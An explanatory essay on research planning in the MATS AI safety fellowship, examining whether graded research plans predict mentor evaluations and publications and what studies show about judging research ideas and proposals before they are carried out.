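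| Exploration | The question, the first few experiments, a date to stop and report | The hypothesis and the form of the output |
| Understanding | The hypothesis, what would refute it, comparisons, dates, a kill criterion | The method, if the first one fails |
| Distillation | The main claims, the missing evidence, a date for the first draft | The wording of the claims, in case the evidence turns out weaker |

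Two MATS projects that the DeepMind team supervised show the difference. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. They had a concrete task from the start, which was to train on data where every example contains the cue and stop the model from learning it, without changing the data. They could have written a full plan in the first week:

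> We will train a model on data that always contains the cue, then test it on data without the cue. A method succeeds if the model ignores the cue and performs about as well as before on everything else. We will try the simplest method first and allow one week for each method. If three methods fail, we will review the task with our mentor.

The wording and time limits here are invented, but the task is real and stayed the same throughout the project. Casademunt and Juang tried several methods that failed and changed datasets before they found a technique that worked, which removes the unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training. A plan that committed them to their first method would have been wrong within weeks.

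Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin had only a broad interest in what changes when a company trains a model to reason step by step. For them, an equally invented first plan would be shorter:

> What does reasoning training change? We will compare a model's next-word predictions before and after training, and investigate the largest differences. On day 10 we will show someone outside the project what we have found and propose a prediction that could fail. If we have no such prediction, we get one more week.

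The comparison showed that the two models mostly agreed. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When Venhoff and Arcuschin supplied the "Wait" themselves, the original model was decent at backtracking too. They now had a hypothesis that the original model can already backtrack but is bad at judging when to do it. They tested this by letting the original model write while the reasoning model decided when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The time to write a full plan was just before that test, when they could say what result they expected and what a different result would mean.

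## Do plan grades predict good research?

In Winter 2023-24, ten MATS alumni graded the cohort's research plans. Rocket and colleagues report median scores of 15/20 for the threat model, 32/40 for the theory of change and 32/40 for planned activities and outputs, and a median total of 76/100. They concluded that most fellows can write an effective plan. But the scores also depend on how generous the graders were, and a median can't show whether the fellows with the best plans went on to do the best research.

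### The 2026 analysis of MATS data

The most direct test is an analysis of MATS's records from May 2026. It is probably an internal working document; its author is anonymous, and it is hosted on a general web-hosting service instead of MATS's site. The overview page, MATS (2026), draws on anonymized applications, mentor evaluations and plan reviews, and includes first-person recommendations for choosing the Autumn 2026 fellows. One technical note ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests an AI coding agent did some of the work. Outsiders can't check the results against the data.

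For each of three cohorts, the author compared fellows' ranking by plan score with their rankings by mentor evaluation and by later publications. A rank correlation (ρ) of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The brackets show rough 95% intervals, based only on the sample sizes.

| Cohort | Plan score and mentor evaluation | Plan score and having a publication |
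|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (Winter 2024-25) | +0.23 (0.00 to 0.44), n = 72 | +0.08 (-0.15 to 0.30), n = 76 |
| 8.0 (Summer 2025) | +0.11 (-0.09 to 0.30), n = 98 | -0.03 (-0.23 to 0.17), n = 100 |
| 9.0 (early 2026) | +0.06 (-0.15 to 0.27), n = 86 | +0.04 (-0.17 to 0.25), n = 87 |

In the three cohorts combined, the correlation between plan grades and mentor evaluations is about +0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25, so there may be a weak link. At +0.13, the fellow with the higher plan grade in a random pair would also have the better mentor evaluation about 54% of the time.

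The decline MATS reports in the mentor correlations may be noise. If the true correlation were the same in all three cohorts, the estimates would still come out in descending order about one time in six, and a gap as big as the one between the first and last cohorts would appear by chance about 29% of the time. MATS notes that the newest and most ambitious rubric agreed least with the mentors, and one possible explanation it gives is that this rubric measures something mentors don't rate, such as how far the work would reduce AI risk. MATS also lists noise as a possible explanation, but the overview page omits it and warns of a "weak and decreasing correlation".

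The pooled correlation between plan grades and publications is about +0.02, with an interval from -0.10 to 0.15, so MATS is too generous in calling the correlations "modest but generally positive". Even a small positive correlation would have been weak evidence that good plans lead to good research, because plan grades helped decide who entered the extension phase, which gave fellows more time to finish a paper.

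### How much could the analysis have missed?

None of these figures cover the Summer 2024 rubric or the plans that the ten alumni graded. The three cohorts that MATS analyzed used different rubrics, so pooling them gives only a rough guide.

The fellows are also a highly selected group. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for Summer 2026, and when everyone is good, differences are small and hard to measure. Similarly, a coding test that MATS used in selection predicted who got in, but among those admitted, its correlation with mentor evaluations was about zero. Plan grades might separate strong from weak researchers in a more mixed group, such as everyone who applies to a funder.

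Mentor evaluations are also an imperfect measure. MATS found that a single "overall quality" factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in them, which it attributes to a halo effect, where a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every specific rating. A plan could therefore show good judgment about research directions that the ratings don't capture separately. In Winter 2023-24, mentors also gave their ratings halfway through the program, around the time the plans were due. If later cohorts kept that schedule, the analysis compares two opinions from the middle of a project and provides little evidence about how the project turned out.

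Noise in either measure also shrinks the correlation between them. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If two graders' scores for the same plans correlate at 0.3, and two mentors' ratings of the same fellows correlate at 0.6, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13, about the pooled figure. Those reliabilities are guesses, but the example shows that plan quality could matter a fair amount even if plan grades predict very little.

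A simpler problem with using publications is that fellows had little time to produce them. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, only 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 had published anything. MATS says they had about six months, but the cohort ran from January to March 2026 and the overview is dated 10 May, so they had closer to two months after the program ended. With so few publications, ρ would have been only about 0.6 even if the 12 published fellows had written the 12 best plans. The two earlier cohorts had more time and their correlations were also near zero, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

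These problems make it hard to conclude that good plans and good research are unrelated. But they don't make the grades more useful, because a program that grades plans has only the noisy score, not the plan's true quality.

### Does writing a plan help anyway?

The correlations support MATS's advice not to treat plan grades as a substitute for mentors' judgments. They are not evidence for or against its other recommendation, to keep the plan as a "forcing function", because every fellow in the analysis had to write one.

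If writing a plan made every fellow's research 10% better, the ranking of fellows would stay the same, and so would the correlation between plan grades and research quality. The fellows with the lowest grades could even benefit most. The fellow with the probe project might discover while writing that no testing team would use the probe, hand in an unconvincing plan, and then switch to a better question. That fellow's low plan grade, followed by good research, would lower the correlation.

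The best evidence that writing a research plan helps concerns grant writing. At the start of the Winter 2023-24 program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident or very confident. Of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their work, 30 received funding. Difficulty writing proposals also became the least common career obstacle, which Rocket and colleagues credit partly to the revised plan assignment.

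Some of that credit is probably deserved, since practicing on a very similar document should help. But there was no control group, and by the end fellows also had ten weeks of work to describe, a mentor who could vouch for them and advice from one of the fund's own grantmakers. The survey question listed the strength of a possible proposal as a possible reason for confidence, and most people have a stronger proposal after ten weeks of research. The 71% success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for similar applicants who had not written a plan.

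Fellows also rated their own skills before and after the program. Theory of change improved the least of the four skills in the survey, by 1.25 points out of 10, compared with 1.35 for research taste, 1.53 for technical depth and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. The plan assignment was largely about theory of change, so one might expect that skill to improve the most if fellows learned much from writing the plan. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because self-ratings are a crude measure and the four scales may not be comparable.

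### Can experts judge research before it happens?

Perhaps MATS's graders did as well as anyone could. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well reviewers' scores for an idea predict the scores for the finished project. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date, had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers had scored the written ideas beforehand, and a newly recruited panel scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

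After people tried the ideas, the average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale, while that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0, erasing the AI ideas' clear lead.

An appendix gives the correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work as +0.16 for human ideas and -0.09 for AI ideas. This is the more worrying result for anyone grading plans, because knowing which human ideas reviewers liked on paper was little help in guessing which would turn out well, even though the average score for human ideas had barely moved on most measures. The samples are tiny, and each correlation could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction. The researchers also had to keep to the method they were given, whereas a fellow whose method fails can try another.

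Si and colleagues examined why scores changed and found that reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed it would work. One wrote that the project would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers seldom examined the details of the experiments, so they missed absent baselines and high running costs that became obvious later. Some AI ideas also won points for impractically ambitious plans. Six proposed having people evaluate the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Removing those six ideas did not change the overall finding.

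### Experts and models on safety proposals

The study closest to grading alignment plans is *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 motivating questions, and recruited ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, a research center, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

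When two researchers independently judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed on the better one 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, researchers agreed with those outside the conversation 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

That low starting figure probably overstates how bad experts are at this. One model wrote all the proposals, and those answering the same question may have been about equally good. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A mentor who has followed a project for five weeks should do better. But a MATS grader who reads a plan without having followed the project is in much the same position as these researchers, so a reliability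 of 0.3 for plan grades seems plausible.

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favorite, meaning that one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these easier pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and the other leading models were within the range of chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is slim.

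Strong general ability does not seem to be enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Part of the difficulty may be that the researchers disagreed with each other, which suggests that models have no agreed right answer to learn from.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how neatly a proposal answered the motivating question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 got 69% right when the proposals answered different questions, which, given its overall score, implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those pairs. Eighteen pairs is a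 very small sample, but a fellow choosing between two versions of one project needs this kind of comparison.

### Asking for a review

A fellow shouldn't ask a model whether a plan is good, or put much weight on its opinion if it offers one. Models are likely to be more useful for questions with checkable answers, such as whether the dataset exists, whether the days in the timetable add up, and whether the plan leaves out a simple baseline. In Si and colleagues' study, one AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gives some support for using models this way. It cites earlier work in which models reviewing finished papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts. That bias matters less when a model is only checking details. A fellow who does want a model to compare two plans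 should run the comparison in both orders and ignore the answer if it changes.

A colleague's overall verdict deserves more weight than a model's, but one quick reading is still weak evidence. It would be better to ask two people to read the plan separately, then discuss it and say how confident they are. Their reasons will often be more useful than their scores. In the probe project, the fellow can't act on "I don't find this exciting", but a warning that the labels will confuse sympathy with agreement could save three weeks.

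Reviewers should also imagine that the main experiment has failed and say what they would still learn from the project, because the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study tended to assume success. If a colleague objects to something the plan doesn't propose, the fellow should fix the text before arguing. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements between experienced researchers arose because one of them had misread the proposal.
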